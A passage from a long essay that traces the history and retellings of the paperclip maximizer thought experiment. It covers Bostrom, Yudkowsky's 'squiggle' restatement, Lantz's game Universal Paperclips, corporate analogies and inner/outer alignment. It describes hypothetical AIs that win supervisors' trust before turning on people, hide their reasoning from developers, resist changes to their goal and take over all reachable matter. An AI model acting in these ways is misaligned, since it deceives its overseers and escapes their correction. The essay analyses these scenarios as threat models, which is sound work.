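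In Chen's version, somebody programs a machine to get as many paperclips as possible, and it starts by collecting them. This is closer to the version on LessWrong's wiki than to the factory in Bostrom's book. Chen credited the example to Bostrom alone and blamed the disaster on "bad programming". She also wrote that the danger comes from a powerful agent "that lacks common sense", whereas Bostrom's machine could understand what its programmers had wanted.

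Bostrom himself had encouraged people to read the example as a warning about instructions. In a remark that later articles about it repeated, he said the product didn't have to be paperclips. If you give an explicit goal to a machine clever enough to invent its own technology and build its own factories, he said, "be careful what you wish for." In the 2003 essay, that warning had followed his description of a false utopia, but here he applied it to the paperclips.

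The website Know Your Meme, which documents internet jokes, has since mixed up the two versions. Its entry credits the 2003 essay with a passage about a paperclip AI that would be better off without humans. That passage isn't in the essay and probably comes from an interview Bostrom gave when the book appeared. The entry also leaves out the essay's well-meaning programmers. It does record some of the example's spread before the book, including a Reddit user's post of LessWrong's article to a forum for programmers in October 2010, which drew about 450 comments.

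The Economist published *Frankenstein's paperclips* in June 2016 as part of a special report. According to its subheading, "techies" do not believe AI will run out of control, but there are other ethical worries. One enthusiast who shared the link online thought the article played down the danger but found it significant that The Economist had published it at all. The title combines two stories that don't match, because the creature in Mary Shelley's novel takes revenge on the scientist who made and abandoned him, while the paperclip machine has nothing to avenge.

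### Universal Paperclips

On 9 October 2017 Frank Lantz, the director of New York University's Game Center, released *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game in which the player acts as the paperclip-making AI. He started it to teach himself the programming language JavaScript and expected to finish in a weekend, but it took nine months. About 450,000 people played it in the first eleven days. 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*, a detailed history of the game, puts the eventual total at two million.

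Frank Lantz's *Universal Paperclips* is a clicker, or incremental, game. *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer 2019) uses a designer's definition of the genre, in which a number rises with little or no effort and the player can spend it to make it rise faster. One of the game's ancestors was *Cow Clicker*, a parody of Facebook games that the games scholar Ian Bogost made in 2010. It gave each player a cow to click once every six hours, and over 50,000 people played it in its first few months. Lantz told Bogost how it could be more fun, and Bogost replied that being no fun was the point.

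*Universal Paperclips* opens with a counter at zero and a button for making a paperclip. Each click uses an inch of wire and adds one to the count. The player sells the clips, adjusts the price to suit public demand, and buys more wire. After a hundred clips the player can buy AutoClippers, which make paperclips without clicking. After 2,000 the machine gains "computational resources", which produce the "operations" it spends on research.

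From then on the main limit is trust. The machine's human supervisors allow it more computing power only as they come to trust it, so the player sets out to please them. Curing male pattern baldness earns 20 points of trust, and world peace earns 12. The machine can also cure cancer, solve global warming, play the stock market, buy out its competitors and give its supervisors large gifts of cash. Computing power brings increasing returns. The code sets the speed at which the machine generates "creativity", another resource for research, with this formula, where *p* is the number of processors:

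speed = log₁₀(*p*) × *p*^1.1 + *p* − 1

In Lantz's game, ten processors generate creativity at a speed of about 21.6 and a hundred at about 416, so ten times the hardware produces creativity about nineteen times as fast. In the terms of Gans's model, gaining strength in the game takes few resources.

The first stage ends when the player releases the HypnoDrones, described in the game as "Autonomous Aerial Brand Ambassadors". The player reads a message that all of Earth's resources are now available for making clips, but never sees what happens to the people. Schmalzer explains that the screen displays only what matters to the machine, which from this point on no longer includes people.

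Three sample screens in the history of the game give an idea of the scale:

| Stage | Paperclips per second | What the player spends | What holds the player back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 5 | Money and operations | Wire, public demand, human trust |
| Earth | 1.3 × 10^15 | Paperclips | Power, drones, the planet's matter |
| Space | 3.7 × 10^50 | Paperclips | Lost probes, the universe's matter |

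In the second stage, harvester drones gather matter, wire drones turn it into wire, and factories turn the wire into paperclips, which the player spends on more drones and factories. On the sample screen, 18 factories make 1.3 quadrillion clips a second, and another factory costs 22 quadrillion. The existing factories make that many in about 17 seconds, and the new one would make that many in about five minutes. The drones collect 4.8 quadrillion grams of matter a second, and 5.9 octillion grams remain, roughly the mass of the Earth. At that rate, collecting it all would take about 39,000 years. If the player instead spent every clip on new factories, the price stayed at 22 quadrillion, and drones and power kept pace without using any clips, output would double about every three and a half minutes and the Earth would be used up in under two hours.

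Progress in the game can be much slower than the runaway growth that believers in an intelligence explosion expect. A reviewer for Vice pointed out that a player who chooses the wrong upgrades can get stuck and have to leave the game running for days.

In the last stage the machine launches probes that copy themselves. One screen shows 2,385 launched probes, 77.6 octillion descendants and less than 0.007% of the universe explored. Fourteen more doublings of the explored share would cover the whole universe. The Vice reviewer had a friend whose counter showed zero to twelve decimal places for a long time, then began to move and passed 20% within hours.

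Some of the probes stop pursuing paperclips, a change the game calls "value drift". The more trust the player gives the probes, the better they work and the more of them drift. On the same screen, the machine has lost 5.9 octillion probes this way, and these "drifters" go to war with the rest. Bostrom's machine could rely on its copies to share its goal, but Lantz made the copying unreliable. The drifters are the only part of the game in which a mind ends up with a goal its maker didn't intend, and that maker is the paperclip machine.

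When the matter has nearly run out, the leader of the defeated drifters offers the machine exile in a new world. Accepting restarts the game with a small bonus. A player who refuses has to take apart the probes, drones, factories and finally the computer's own memory to get the last of the wire, until only the original button remains. Schmalzer counts 120 final clicks, and the Vice reviewer had 92 inches of wire left at that point. The total is thirty septendecillion paperclips, a three followed by 55 zeros. JavaScript can't track a number that long exactly, so Lantz wrote code to change individual digits on the screen as the count slowed to a stop.

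### What the game teaches

Lantz told GamesBeat, in *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*, that he had been following the debate on AI safety and thought it was the perfect theme for a clicker. He told PC Games Insider, in *Going where no clicker game has gone before*, that he wanted "playable philosophy" that would let people feel what it is like to pursue an arbitrary goal with all their cleverness. This is the possibility claim, and a player feels some of its force after an hour of caring about the price of wire.

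The player is an imperfect example, though. People who play for hours still want to eat, and they want the paperclips because getting them is fun. Lantz conceded this when he said there is no reason to make the number go up "except that it's fun to make this number go up". So paperclips are not a player's final goal, and the game doesn't show that a mind could have them as its only final goal. Near the end of the game, the Vice reviewer felt the stupidity of the goal, "maybe any goal", which is close to Gowers's objection.

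The game follows the theory more closely in having the machine behave well before it turns on people. Lantz said he knew from the start that the player would do amazing things to prove the machine's loyalty and then "throw all of it under the bus" as soon as possible. Yudkowsky told Wired that he approved of how the machine builds its HypnoDrones and waits until it is ready to use them, and of there being no long war with humanity. The machine's cures for cancer and baldness are the sort of evidence that would mislead a supervisor into trusting it.

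The opening screen of *Universal Paperclips* has a welcome message, a counter and a button, but no one gives an order. Reviewers added the order. Vice described Bostrom's machine as one that people had "instructed only" to make paperclips. Business Insider, in *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips*, referred readers to Bostrom's 2003 essay. The history of the game quotes Bostrom's sentence about the well-meaning programmers and their big mistake, but a few lines later it describes the player's machine as "tasked with" making paperclips, which the machine in Bostrom's sentence was not.

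Schmalzer quotes Bostrom's paperclip factories and his false utopia together, then calls the game's human world, where diseases are cured and the climate is repaired, a false utopia. Bostrom had presented the false utopia as a separate, subtler error. Schmalzer also reads Bostrom's phrase about resisting any change to the goal as a prediction of how humans would react, though Bostrom was describing the machine.

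Other players thought the game was about something else. In Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, an art critic described feeling, after a few hours of play, like an amateur researcher lending computing power to a confined AI so that it could rehearse an extinction. One reviewer found the parallel with capitalism "hard to escape" and described financial markets as an intelligence spread across many people that nobody can control.

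### Companies as the maximizers

Two science fiction writers took up that last idea in December 2017. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017), which BuzzFeed published on 18 December, opens with a version of the paperclip factory story that Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, had given a magazine. In Musk's version, an AI assigned to pick strawberries keeps redesigning itself and eventually destroys civilization to grow more of them.

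Chiang asked why businessmen found the story so plausible. He argued that billionaires such as Musk and Bill Gates assume a superintelligent machine would stop at nothing because that was how they had run their companies. He wrote that they had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", and Salon put that line at the head of its report two days later, *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017). The blogger Tim Boucher picked out a later passage in which Chiang calls for the machines, by which he meant companies, to "wake up" and notice the effects of what they do.

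Charles Stross made a similar case later that month in a keynote at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig, and posted the text as *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018). According to Boing Boing's summary (2017), he argued that companies are "slow AIs" that show what happens when people build something to optimize for one kind of growth above every moral consideration. He also argued that the tech billionaires who fear runaway machines are projecting onto computers a fear of the businesses they nominally command.

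The comparison can be made step by step:

1. A company measures its success in money, and needs money for anything else it was founded to do.
2. Its managers look for whatever brings in the most.
3. Harm to outsiders counts only if it leads to fines, lawsuits or lost customers.
4. Nobody involved has to be malicious, and if a manager objects, the owners can find another.

The company version gives a more interesting account of where the goal comes from than the strawberry story does. Usually nobody orders a brewery to care only about revenue, but breweries that lose money close, and those still open behave as if revenue were their goal. Hubinger and colleagues compared this process, selection, to training, so the company version resembles the training reading in this respect. It also resembles a failure of outer alignment. A society lets companies keep their profits because profit often goes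 with making things that people want, and trouble starts when companies can profit without making such things. The Vice reviewer drew this moral from the game: "We build markets to make us prosperous and they impoverish us."

In 2003 Bostrom had excluded companies from his definition of superintelligence because they are too loosely integrated, noting that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Stross called companies slow and never claimed they were brilliant, so this doesn't refute him, but it does limit what can be concluded from the comparison. The machine destroys the world because nobody can outwit it, whereas a company depends on employees who can refuse, and a parliament can outlaw what it does.

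A commenter in MetaFilter's *Dude you broke the future* (2018) raised a related objection, that companies adapt to customers, competitors and governments, while the paperclip machine pursues an arbitrary goal unconnected to outside feedback. This is partly right. Lantz's machine constantly responds to its surroundings, and courts public opinion better than most companies do, but nothing it learns changes its goal. Outsiders can sometimes change a company's goals, for example by taxing its pollution or buying its shares.

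Scott Alexander, the author of the blog Slate Star Codex, objected to the conclusion about AI. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), he imagined someone arguing that because fusion power plants would resemble stars, stars are the real fusion power plants and nobody will ever build the other kind. Paperclip machines may still be possible even if companies behave like them. Chiang's account of what billionaires fear also doesn't settle whether the fear is justified. Nor does it fit the example's origins very well, since Bostrom was an academic and Yudkowsky worked for a small institute when they began to write about paperclips.

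Hibbard worried in 2003 about the machines that companies might build, whereas Chiang and Stross saw the companies themselves as the danger. Mishra (2025) still used the comparison in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, where he applied Stross's essay to AI and education and wrote that it had changed how he thought.

### Clippy, a prank and a parody

The example also became a source of jokes, many of which play on Clippy, Microsoft's animated paperclip, and its greeting, "It looks like you're writing a letter". The old LessWrong Wiki redirects "Clippy" to its entry on the paperclip maximizer. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI*, a review of Lantz's game, has the subheading "Hi! It looks like you're trying to enslave humanity..."

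People disliked the Office assistant, also a paperclip, because it misjudged what they wanted and kept on helping. A joke that merges it with the maximizer therefore turns the maximizer into a program that is too eager to help, which is the instruction reading. The pseudonymous writer Gwern borrowed the assistant's phrase for a short story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, that starts differently. A researcher is running an evolutionary search for better AI designs and has to repeat his experiments because a reviewer wants error bars.

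Within the AI industry, a paperclip can work as a joke without explanation. An Anthropic employee reportedly sent thousands of paperclips shaped like OpenAI's logo to the office of OpenAI, the rival company that makes ChatGPT. The prank implied that OpenAI was building the paperclip maximizer.

In *Back to Square One*, a spoof research paper for April Fools' Day, Ashley, Kanervisto and Bennett (2021) describe "AlphaChute", an AI with superhuman skill at Chutes and Ladders. The game is pure luck and offers only one possible action, so the proof that AlphaChute plays perfectly is trivial. In the broader impact section, they cite "a half-remembered advertisement" for Bostrom's book to support the claim that all superhuman machines eventually produce limitless paperclips "via some arcane process". A footnote limits the supply to the material the machine can ever reach. They add that people like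 to ramble incoherently about this at parties, citing personal communication with every researcher in the field. They welcome the paperclips as a remedy for the shortage of office supplies that working from home might cause.

In their version, nobody gives the machine a goal. Any sufficiently intelligent system ends up making paperclips, which is the reverse of the orthogonality thesis. The joke works on readers who remember the paperclips but have forgotten the argument, and Ashley and colleagues evidently expected many such readers.

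### The story as science fiction

By 2025 researchers were using the example as test material. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) tested whether robots running on current AI models would behave better than the robots in fiction. All three worked at Google DeepMind, and Majumdar was also at Princeton. They had a language model list 824 works in which a machine makes an important decision and write multiple-choice questions about those decisions, with good and bad answers. The list included 95 works of non-fiction, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among them.

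In the paperclip question, the machine says that humans created it to optimize paperclip production and that it could convert all atoms, including those in people, into paperclips. It then asks what it should do. The human judges approved five of the seven answers, including one in which the machine stops and asks its creators for clarification. They rejected the two in which it puts paperclips first. Google's Gemini model, using a written list of rules that the researchers had derived from other stories, chose the same five.

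On the 51 questions that people had labelled, the model agreed with the human judges 79.4% of the time without rules and 95.8% with them. The decisions of the machines in the original stories agreed with the judges 21.2% of the time. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that current models are highly aligned with human values compared with the AIs in fiction, but the paperclip question is weak evidence for this. It mentions the conversion of human beings before asking for a decision, so the acceptable answers are easy to spot. An intelligent paperclip maximizer would choose them too, for the same reason that Lantz's machine cures cancer. The scenario also differs from Bostrom's, in which the machine has no doubt about what to do. The researchers acknowledge that the language model worked from memory and sometimes got a plot wrong, but they consider this harmless because an invented dilemma can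 be just as hard as the original.

Like Chiang, other critics of the technology industry use the story as evidence about the people who believe it. The Liberati's *Tech and the future part two* (2026), subtitled "why does Silicon Valley dream of electric paperclips?", traces the outlook of Musk and of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to Bostrom's book. It pairs the thought experiment with an anecdote from Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), in which Musk takes a video game called *Evil Genius*, once made by DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, as proof that Hassabis wants to rule the world.

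Chen and The Liberati wrote nearly twelve years apart for quite different purposes, yet both have somebody hand the machine its paperclips:

| Retelling | How the machine gets its goal | The moral |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, 2014 | People "programmed" it | Bad programming can be fatal |
| Vice, on the game of 2017 | People "instructed" it | Optimizing for one thing ends up defeating itself |
| Schmalzer, 2019 | It is "tasked" with the job | Machines push badly defined rules to extremes |
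| Ashley and colleagues, 2021 | It needs none; any superhuman machine makes paperclips | A joke about how vaguely people remember Bostrom |
| Sermanet and colleagues, 2025 | Humans "created" it "to optimize" production | A machine should put people before its task |
| The Liberati, 2026 | It is "given the task" | The story is a key to how tech leaders think |

The middle column doesn't mention training. "Given the task" is only three words long, and anyone who has used a computer understands it. Explaining a goal that emerges from training takes a paragraph, and a reader who then meets the word "paperclips" will wonder why an office product is mentioned.

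The largest figure for the story's reach is the game's two million players. Know Your Meme's entry has a counter reading 56,249, apparently the number of views. Neither figure measures how many people know the story, or how many of them could explain why the machine wants paperclips.

In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun accepts the usual version, in which somebody gives a capable AI one objective, but questions whether the result is so bad. He suspects that a world committed to making paperclips would be "surprisingly rich". He has a point, because mass production of anything needs mines, power stations and a lot of science. Arbital's story of aliens who pay for paperclips relies on the same fact. But the AI would treat that richness only as a means of making paperclips. In Lantz's game, the player builds up all of it and then takes it apart to make the last few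 paperclips.

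## Yudkowsky's restatement and the renaming, 2018 to 2023

In December 2018, four years after Bostrom's book put the paperclip machine in a factory, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that the original idea had been different. In his account, an "utter alignment failure" leaves a superintelligence with a utility function that "seems randomly-rolled" from a human point of view. Whatever yields the most utility per gram under that function happens to be "tiny molecular structures resembling a paperclip", though nobody wants paperclips or asks for them.

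The phrase about utility per gram explains why the paperclips are so small. A steel office paperclip weighs about a gram and contains roughly 10^22 atoms. If the machine's utility function counts paperclip shapes regardless of size, and a string of 1,000 atoms can form one, then a gram of matter is worth 1 as an office paperclip and about 10^19 as molecular ones. The machine would therefore have no reason to make the office kind.

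If Bostrom's engineers had defined a paperclip by its shape and forgotten to specify its size, their factory AI would also fill the universe with paperclip-shaped molecules. Yudkowsky's version therefore differs from the popular one in how the AI got its goal, which was "randomly-rolled" rather than chosen by engineers.

### How a research AI gets there

Yudkowsky explained the process in a longer passage that his colleague Rob Bensinger quoted and that later appeared in a LessWrong discussion. Yudkowsky must have written it after November 2015, because it mentions TensorFlow, the machine-learning software that Google released that month.

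In this account, a company is trying to teach a research AI something sensible, perhaps to obey human orders safely, and the AI seems to be learning it. Its preferences are hard to read because they are spread across several neural networks, and parts of the system modify themselves. The engineers fix the misbehaviour they notice, which leaves the problems that are harder to see. Eventually the AI understands people well enough to predict what earns a reward and what its supervisors don't want to hear. The engineers take its good behaviour as a sign that the training worked and make the system bigger.

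In this scenario, the developers catch the AI trying to hide its reasoning six times and miss the seventh attempt. One person says "slow down", and another points out that China and Russia have both stolen a copy of the code from six months earlier. The AI builds a second agent, which improves itself more freely. The goal that finally reshapes everything within reach grew out of some criterion that may once have concerned a reward counter on a graphics chip.

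Yudkowsky added that the best use of matter under this goal might be a molecule shaped roughly like a paperclip. He called the idea of a paperclip factory AI "silly" and "a distortion of the original example". The person who brought the passage to LessWrong thought Yudkowsky would agree that this particular shape was very improbable and only an example.

Arbital's entry on the word "paperclip", which is undated but probably older than the December post, gives a similar explanation. It blames the popular press for the factory story and says a paperclip factory would be unlikely to run on a frontier research AI. It gives two examples of how the goal might arise: a research AI fails to preserve the utility function its makers thought it had, or the makers badly specify the rule by which it learns values.

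The press is only partly to blame for the factory version. Journalists spread it, but Bostrom had used it in his own book, and he is the only person besides Yudkowsky with a claim to having originated the example.

### The words "inner" and "outer"

In his December post, Yudkowsky mentions an alignment failure without saying whether it is inner or outer. Hubinger and colleagues published those terms the following year in their paper on learned optimization. In the paper, outer alignment means that the "base objective" used to train the system matches what the programmers want, and inner alignment means that the "mesa-objective" the trained system pursues matches the base objective.

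The paperclip stories look like this in those terms:

| Version | What the builders want | What they specify or reward | What the machine pursues | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's factory, 2014 | A reasonable supply of paperclips | As many paperclips as possible | As many paperclips as possible | Outer |
| A purely inner failure | An AI that obeys orders safely | Safe obedience, measured perfectly | Worthless molecules | Inner |
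| Yudkowsky's longer account | An AI that obeys orders safely | Behaviour that satisfies supervisors | Worthless molecules, perhaps | Both |

Yudkowsky's account only partly fits the second row. The supervisors in it reward whatever looks good to them, so an AI can earn that reward by hiding what they wouldn't like. Better rewards might have helped them, whereas in a purely inner failure the rewards are already perfect. The badly specified learning rule that Arbital describes is also closer to an outer failure, because the mistake is in what the builders wrote down.

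The new vocabulary was still useful. Yudkowsky had needed a long paragraph to explain what went wrong in his version, and after 2019 he could do it in two words. But those words made his complaint sound more precise than his earlier explanations had been, because they describe a single kind of mistake and he had described a company making several.

### The posts of October 2022

On 27 October 2022 Yudkowsky returned to the subject on Twitter, this time referring to inner alignment. In the exchange that followed, he wrote "this is exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and called the related lesson "false and not valuable".

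Yudkowsky evidently rejected the lesson that a machine will obey a foolish order too well. He had attacked part of it in 2003, two months after his first known mention of paperclips, when he told Hibbard that it was dangerous to believe AIs just do what they're told. In his view, the popular story, in which people destroy the world by ordering a machine to make paperclips, is false because it assumes they can give a machine the goal they name, which nobody knows how to do.

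"False" is too strong for the whole story, however, because it includes the claim that if a very powerful machine had such a goal, it would be catastrophic and would resist correction. Yudkowsky had argued for that claim for years, and it applies whether the goal came from an order or from training.

The posts confused people who had been using the example in good faith. In January 2023 a LessWrong member wrote that the posts had made them question their sanity, and asked why everyone used the metaphor if it was wrong. The usual version was in Bostrom's book and in the introduction to AI risk on the popular blog Wait But Why. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had told a similar story about a stamp-collecting machine, inspired by a blog post by Nate Soares, who ran Yudkowsky's institute for years.

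One replier agreed with Yudkowsky that it isn't useful to warn people against giving a machine a stupid goal, but thought it was useful to warn them that a machine that does exactly what you say will exploit any imprecision in how you say it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The replier thought paperclips illustrated this well, which would explain their popularity. Yudkowsky's lesson was that training is a very imprecise way of telling a machine what you want, more like evolution than like giving an order. Molecular squiggles suit that lesson better because a badly learned goal is unlikely to involve office supplies.

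Another member asked why Yudkowsky had let almost everyone misread a famous metaphor for a decade before posting an unclear tweet about it. This exaggerates the delay, since the factory version spread mainly after 2014 and he had objected by December 2018 at the latest. He could have objected more clearly, though, and a tweet is a poor place to correct a story that most people know from a bestselling book.

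### Renaming the wiki entry

By 5 April 2023, LessWrong had renamed its wiki entry "Squiggle Maximizer (formerly 'Paperclip maximizer')". GreaterWrong's older copy of the entry, last edited on 23 September 2020, is titled "Paperclip Maximizer" and credits Bostrom with the first description. A bibliography lists the entry as LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizers* (2022) and reproduces the old opening. The renaming probably came in the months after the October posts, though a bibliographer's date is weak evidence for this.

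Raymond Arnold, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, made the important changes in two edits:

| Version of the entry | Where the example came from | The original lesson |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | "First described by Bostrom (2003)" | No account of one |
| Arnold's larger edit | Conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom, around 2003 | Inner alignment failure, stated as fact |
| Arnold's smaller edit | Yudkowsky, on the Extropians' mailing list | Inner alignment failure, according to Yudkowsky |

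The entry's revision history on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, shows who made each edit and how many characters it added and removed. Arnold's smaller edit added 73 characters and removed 61, which exactly matches the wording changes in the last row, so those changes clearly came from that edit.

The smaller edit improved the entry in one respect. The larger edit had presented it as historical fact that the example was always about inner alignment. The smaller edit said instead that Yudkowsky "has since stated" this, so readers could tell that the claim was a later recollection by one of the two people involved.

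The change of credit is harder to judge. Yudkowsky has the best claim to the first mention of paperclips, and nobody has produced a record of the conversations mentioned in the larger edit. But the revised sentence credits him with first mentioning the *squiggle* maximizer on the Extropians' list, and his message there does not mention squiggles.

Arnold's larger edit also removed a sentence saying that, at roughly human intelligence, the machine would collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or start making them. That behavior makes sense if the machine wants office paperclips, but molecular squiggles can't be bought. Much of the old entry remained, including Bostrom's phrase about paperclip manufacturing facilities and the advice that a safe AI would have to be "programmed explicitly" with human values or with the ability to infer them. That advice fits a scenario in which programmers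 choose the goals, as they do in Bostrom's 2003 essay. An editor who fully accepted the new historical note would have had to rewrite the advice, because on the training reading the difficulty is that nobody knows how to program any chosen goal into a trained system.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the edit of 5 April 2023. According to the old text on LessWrong, any future AI with general abilities would destroy us unless its final goal was human values, and human values "don't spontaneously emerge" from a generic optimization process. Greenblatt limited the claim to an AI with full power over everything it can reach, and replaced destroying us with destroying most of the future's potential from a human perspective. He also required only something "sufficiently close" to human values, and wrote that such values "seem unlikely" to emerge by themselves. He explained that human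 values may be a small target among all possible minds, but are a larger one among the minds that evolution produces, and larger still among humans.

These qualifications matter more to the training reading than the new name does. If a trained system resembles an evolved animal more than a mind chosen at random, "randomly-rolled" poorly describes its likely goal.

### The quarrel over the name

LessWrong members objected to the renaming almost at once. One conceded that it might help spread awareness of squiggles but thought it made no sense, because the two phrases have different meanings and implications. The paperclip maximizer as people usually understand it, a machine that makes ordinary paperclips, is not an example of a squiggle maximizer. The origin of a phrase doesn't settle what it means now, even if the two ideas started out as one.

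This is a good argument, because even if Yudkowsky remembers perfectly, we would know only what he meant in 2003. Millions of people have since learned the factory story as the paperclip maximizer, and they are using English correctly when they call it that.

Critics also disliked seeing the paperclip maximizer disappear from the record as a concept with its own meaning and lessons. LessWrong uses its wiki entries as labels for posts, so everything filed under paperclips moved to the new heading. GreaterWrong's copy of the list includes posts about Lantz's game, the article in The Economist and a Halloween costume, and none of the titles contains the word "squiggle". Writers seem to have ignored the change, since posts from October 2023, April 2025 and July 2025 still have "paperclip maximizer" in their titles.

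The new definition also doesn't make the distinction that the new name was supposed to make. It defines a squiggle maximizer as an AI whose utility function values something that humans would consider almost worthless, such as paperclip-shaped molecular squiggles. A factory AI that fills the universe with office paperclips also meets this definition. Only the historical note mentions how the AI acquired its goal, so a reader who skips it will learn only that the paperclips are now molecular in size.

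Another member asked whether every inner alignment failure produces a squiggle maximizer or whether squiggles are only one possible result. The definition of inner alignment allows other results. An AI trained to make people healthy might come to care about their physical fitness instead, which would be an inner failure but might still leave people in the world. Yudkowsky's version needs a separate argument that the learned goal will be worthless, and one critic asked where anyone had made it.

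The same critic defended the old story, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns the universe into paperclips, as a way to teach beginners. Nobody believes exactly this will happen, but a newcomer can grasp from one sentence that a harmless goal can have terrible results. The squiggle version starts from a theory about what training does to minds, which a newcomer has no reason yet to believe.

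### Why the popular version misleads

People who defend the correction worry about the lesson beginners take from the story. In one LessWrong essay's version, John asks a superintelligent AI called Mary for as many paperclips as she can get. She empties his bank account, trades Bitcoin, opens factories and turns the Eiffel Tower into paperclips. Told this way, Mary sounds like a malicious genie, and the reader concludes that John should have asked for only ten paperclips.

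The essay then changes the story. John asks for ten paperclips, and Mary ignores him and makes huge numbers of them. When he asks for a million dollars and a holiday in Bali, she still makes paperclips. Some quirk of her design and training data has left her wanting them, and John can't fix that by wording his requests better. If wording were the only difficulty, the essayist argues, something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics could solve it.

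This is the best reason for the correction, and it doesn't depend on what Yudkowsky meant in 2003. Some newcomers do draw the conclusion the essayist feared. In one forum exchange, a newcomer argued that such worries no longer apply to chatbots because companies train them directly on human preferences, and asked whether more and better training of that kind would fix any remaining problems. The person defending the squiggle version replied that the newcomer was solving the outer problem. Human feedback covers a limited range of situations, so a system can earn perfect approval in training and still have learned something other than what people wanted, which shows only when its circumstances change.

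Bostrom spent several pages of his chapter on why asking for exactly a million paperclips might not stop the machine, and he discussed engineers who had already tried to be careful. A reader of the whole chapter would not conclude that better wording is easy, but most people know a version only a sentence or two long, which leaves room for that conclusion.

The popular story can also make people dismiss the risk altogether. A commenter in the January 2023 discussion pointed out that nobody will actually build a paperclip maximizer, so people who examine the story closely may wrongly conclude that AI is safe. Another thought that if engineers did make a crude mistake about goals, they would be more likely to choose something like "happiness" than a quantity of objects. Hibbard had proposed much the same thing in 2001, which suggests that the smiling faces would have been a better standard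 example than the paperclips for either lesson, because they come from a real proposal.

The people who renamed the entry mistook a problem of teaching for a problem of history. Separate, linked entries for the factory story and the squiggle story would have warned beginners just as well and met most of the objections.

### The restatement and the texts of 2003

Yudkowsky didn't explain in his March 2003 message how the machine got its goal, so the message is compatible with what he said in 2018 but doesn't support it. His writings from the following year don't settle the question either. By the end of May 2003 he had worked out how training could lead to a worthless universe, but he illustrated this with mannequins, and in February 2004 he wrote about a paperclip machine as though somebody might build one on purpose.

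Yudkowsky's definition on Arbital also leaves out where the goal came from, so it applies equally to Bostrom's factory AI and to the research AI that went wrong.

Yudkowsky's account of what he meant is evidence, but it came fifteen years later, after the factory version had given him a reason to dislike the other reading. He had also spent most of that time arguing about mannequins, smiling faces and neural networks, and could easily have come to remember the paperclips as part of the same argument. In 2023 he offered $200 for the fuller message, which would have supported his account, but nobody is known to have found it.

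### The story in August 2026

More than three years after the renaming, Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, still asked readers to imagine that "we program a superintelligent AI to optimize the production of paperclips." He credits the story to Bostrom and tells it just after the legend of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and some jokes about genies who grant wishes. In his version, people become paperclips, as Midas's loved ones became gold. Arun, the computer scientist who wondered whether a world of paperclip-making would be so bad, likewise introduces it as an example of "poorly specified" AI.

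Heylighen cites several of Yudkowsky's works, including the 2011 paper on complex values. He calls the smiling faces example a "slightly more realistic version" of the paperclip fable. In his telling, a machine meant to make people happy notices that happy people tend to smile, and adopts the number of smiles as its measure of success. This is closer to the training reading than anything in his paperclip story. But he treats both as examples of badly specified values, along with schools that teach to the test and universities that judge researchers by how many papers they publish.

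His answer is close to the one that defenders of the squiggle version expect from people who know only the popular story. He argues that nobody can write down human values completely, but that nobody needs to, because language models absorb them from human writing. The remaining task is to make sure the models apply what they have learned. This would largely solve John's problem with his wording, but it wouldn't help if training had left the model with some other goal.

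Heylighen argues against that possibility. He writes that living things have goals of their own because they must constantly maintain themselves or die, and natural selection has removed the ones that didn't try. In his view, a language model is under no such pressure and takes its goals from the user's prompt, so it has no hidden purpose. Whether he is right depends on what training does to a model, and the comparison with organisms can't settle that by itself. Hubinger and colleagues drew a more worrying conclusion from the same comparison, since training also keeps what scores well and discards the rest.

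He also doubts that any machine could maximize anything in the real world, because the number of possible consequences grows explosively as different factors interact. No computer could evaluate them all, he argues, and a realistic utility function would be impossible to compute. This objection would apply to squiggles as much as to paperclips. But Arbital's definition allows for a machine with limited computing power, which only has to prefer the plan it expects to yield the most paperclips among those it has evaluated. Companies choose between plans this way, without foreseeing every consequence.

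## The argument that training would produce worthless goals, 2024 to 2026

The training reading combines two claims: that a trained machine may end up with a goal nobody intended, and that this goal would be worthless to people. Hubinger and colleagues had described how the first could happen. The second needs its own argument, because training could fail to produce the intended goal and still produce one that people value. One critic, who was otherwise interested in this line of research, complained that Yudkowsky tends to explain how a trained goal can differ from the intended one and then skip to the conclusion that almost every possible goal is worthless, "like paperclips".

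Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, tried to supply the missing argument in 2024. He wrote down the version of Yudkowsky's case that he wished he'd had a few years earlier. He didn't claim it was new or that Yudkowsky would accept it, and he didn't endorse it himself. Following the renaming on LessWrong, he called the machine a squiggle maximizer, and he argued that AIs might turn into one as they became more intelligent.

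### From compression to squiggles

Ngo began by claiming that becoming more intelligent requires compressing what one knows. He treated intelligence as the ability to find patterns and use them. Someone who recognizes a cat in a grid of pixels doesn't have to store every pixel, only the cat and whatever details don't fit the pattern. Scientific laws compress much larger bodies of fact in the same way. Marcus Hutter, who defined AIXI, had championed this view and set up a prize for compressing text. Ngo left open how a machine would compress its knowledge, since he needed only the claim that strong forces push a superintelligence's picture of the world towards a highly compressed form.

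He then asked which goals would be simplest to represent, and picked out two properties. The first is that a goal is *decomposable*, meaning the machine can evaluate it by judging many small parts separately and adding up the results. The number of squiggles in a region is decomposable over space, because the machine can count them in one tiny volume after another. Justice and freedom are not, because nobody could judge how much of either there is in a space a few billionths of a metre wide.

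A sum shows how a decomposable goal leads to a universe full of one thing. Suppose that the machine divides everything it can reach into *N* equal cells and scores each cell by the same rule *v*:

total value = v(cell 1) + v(cell 2) + … + v(cell N)

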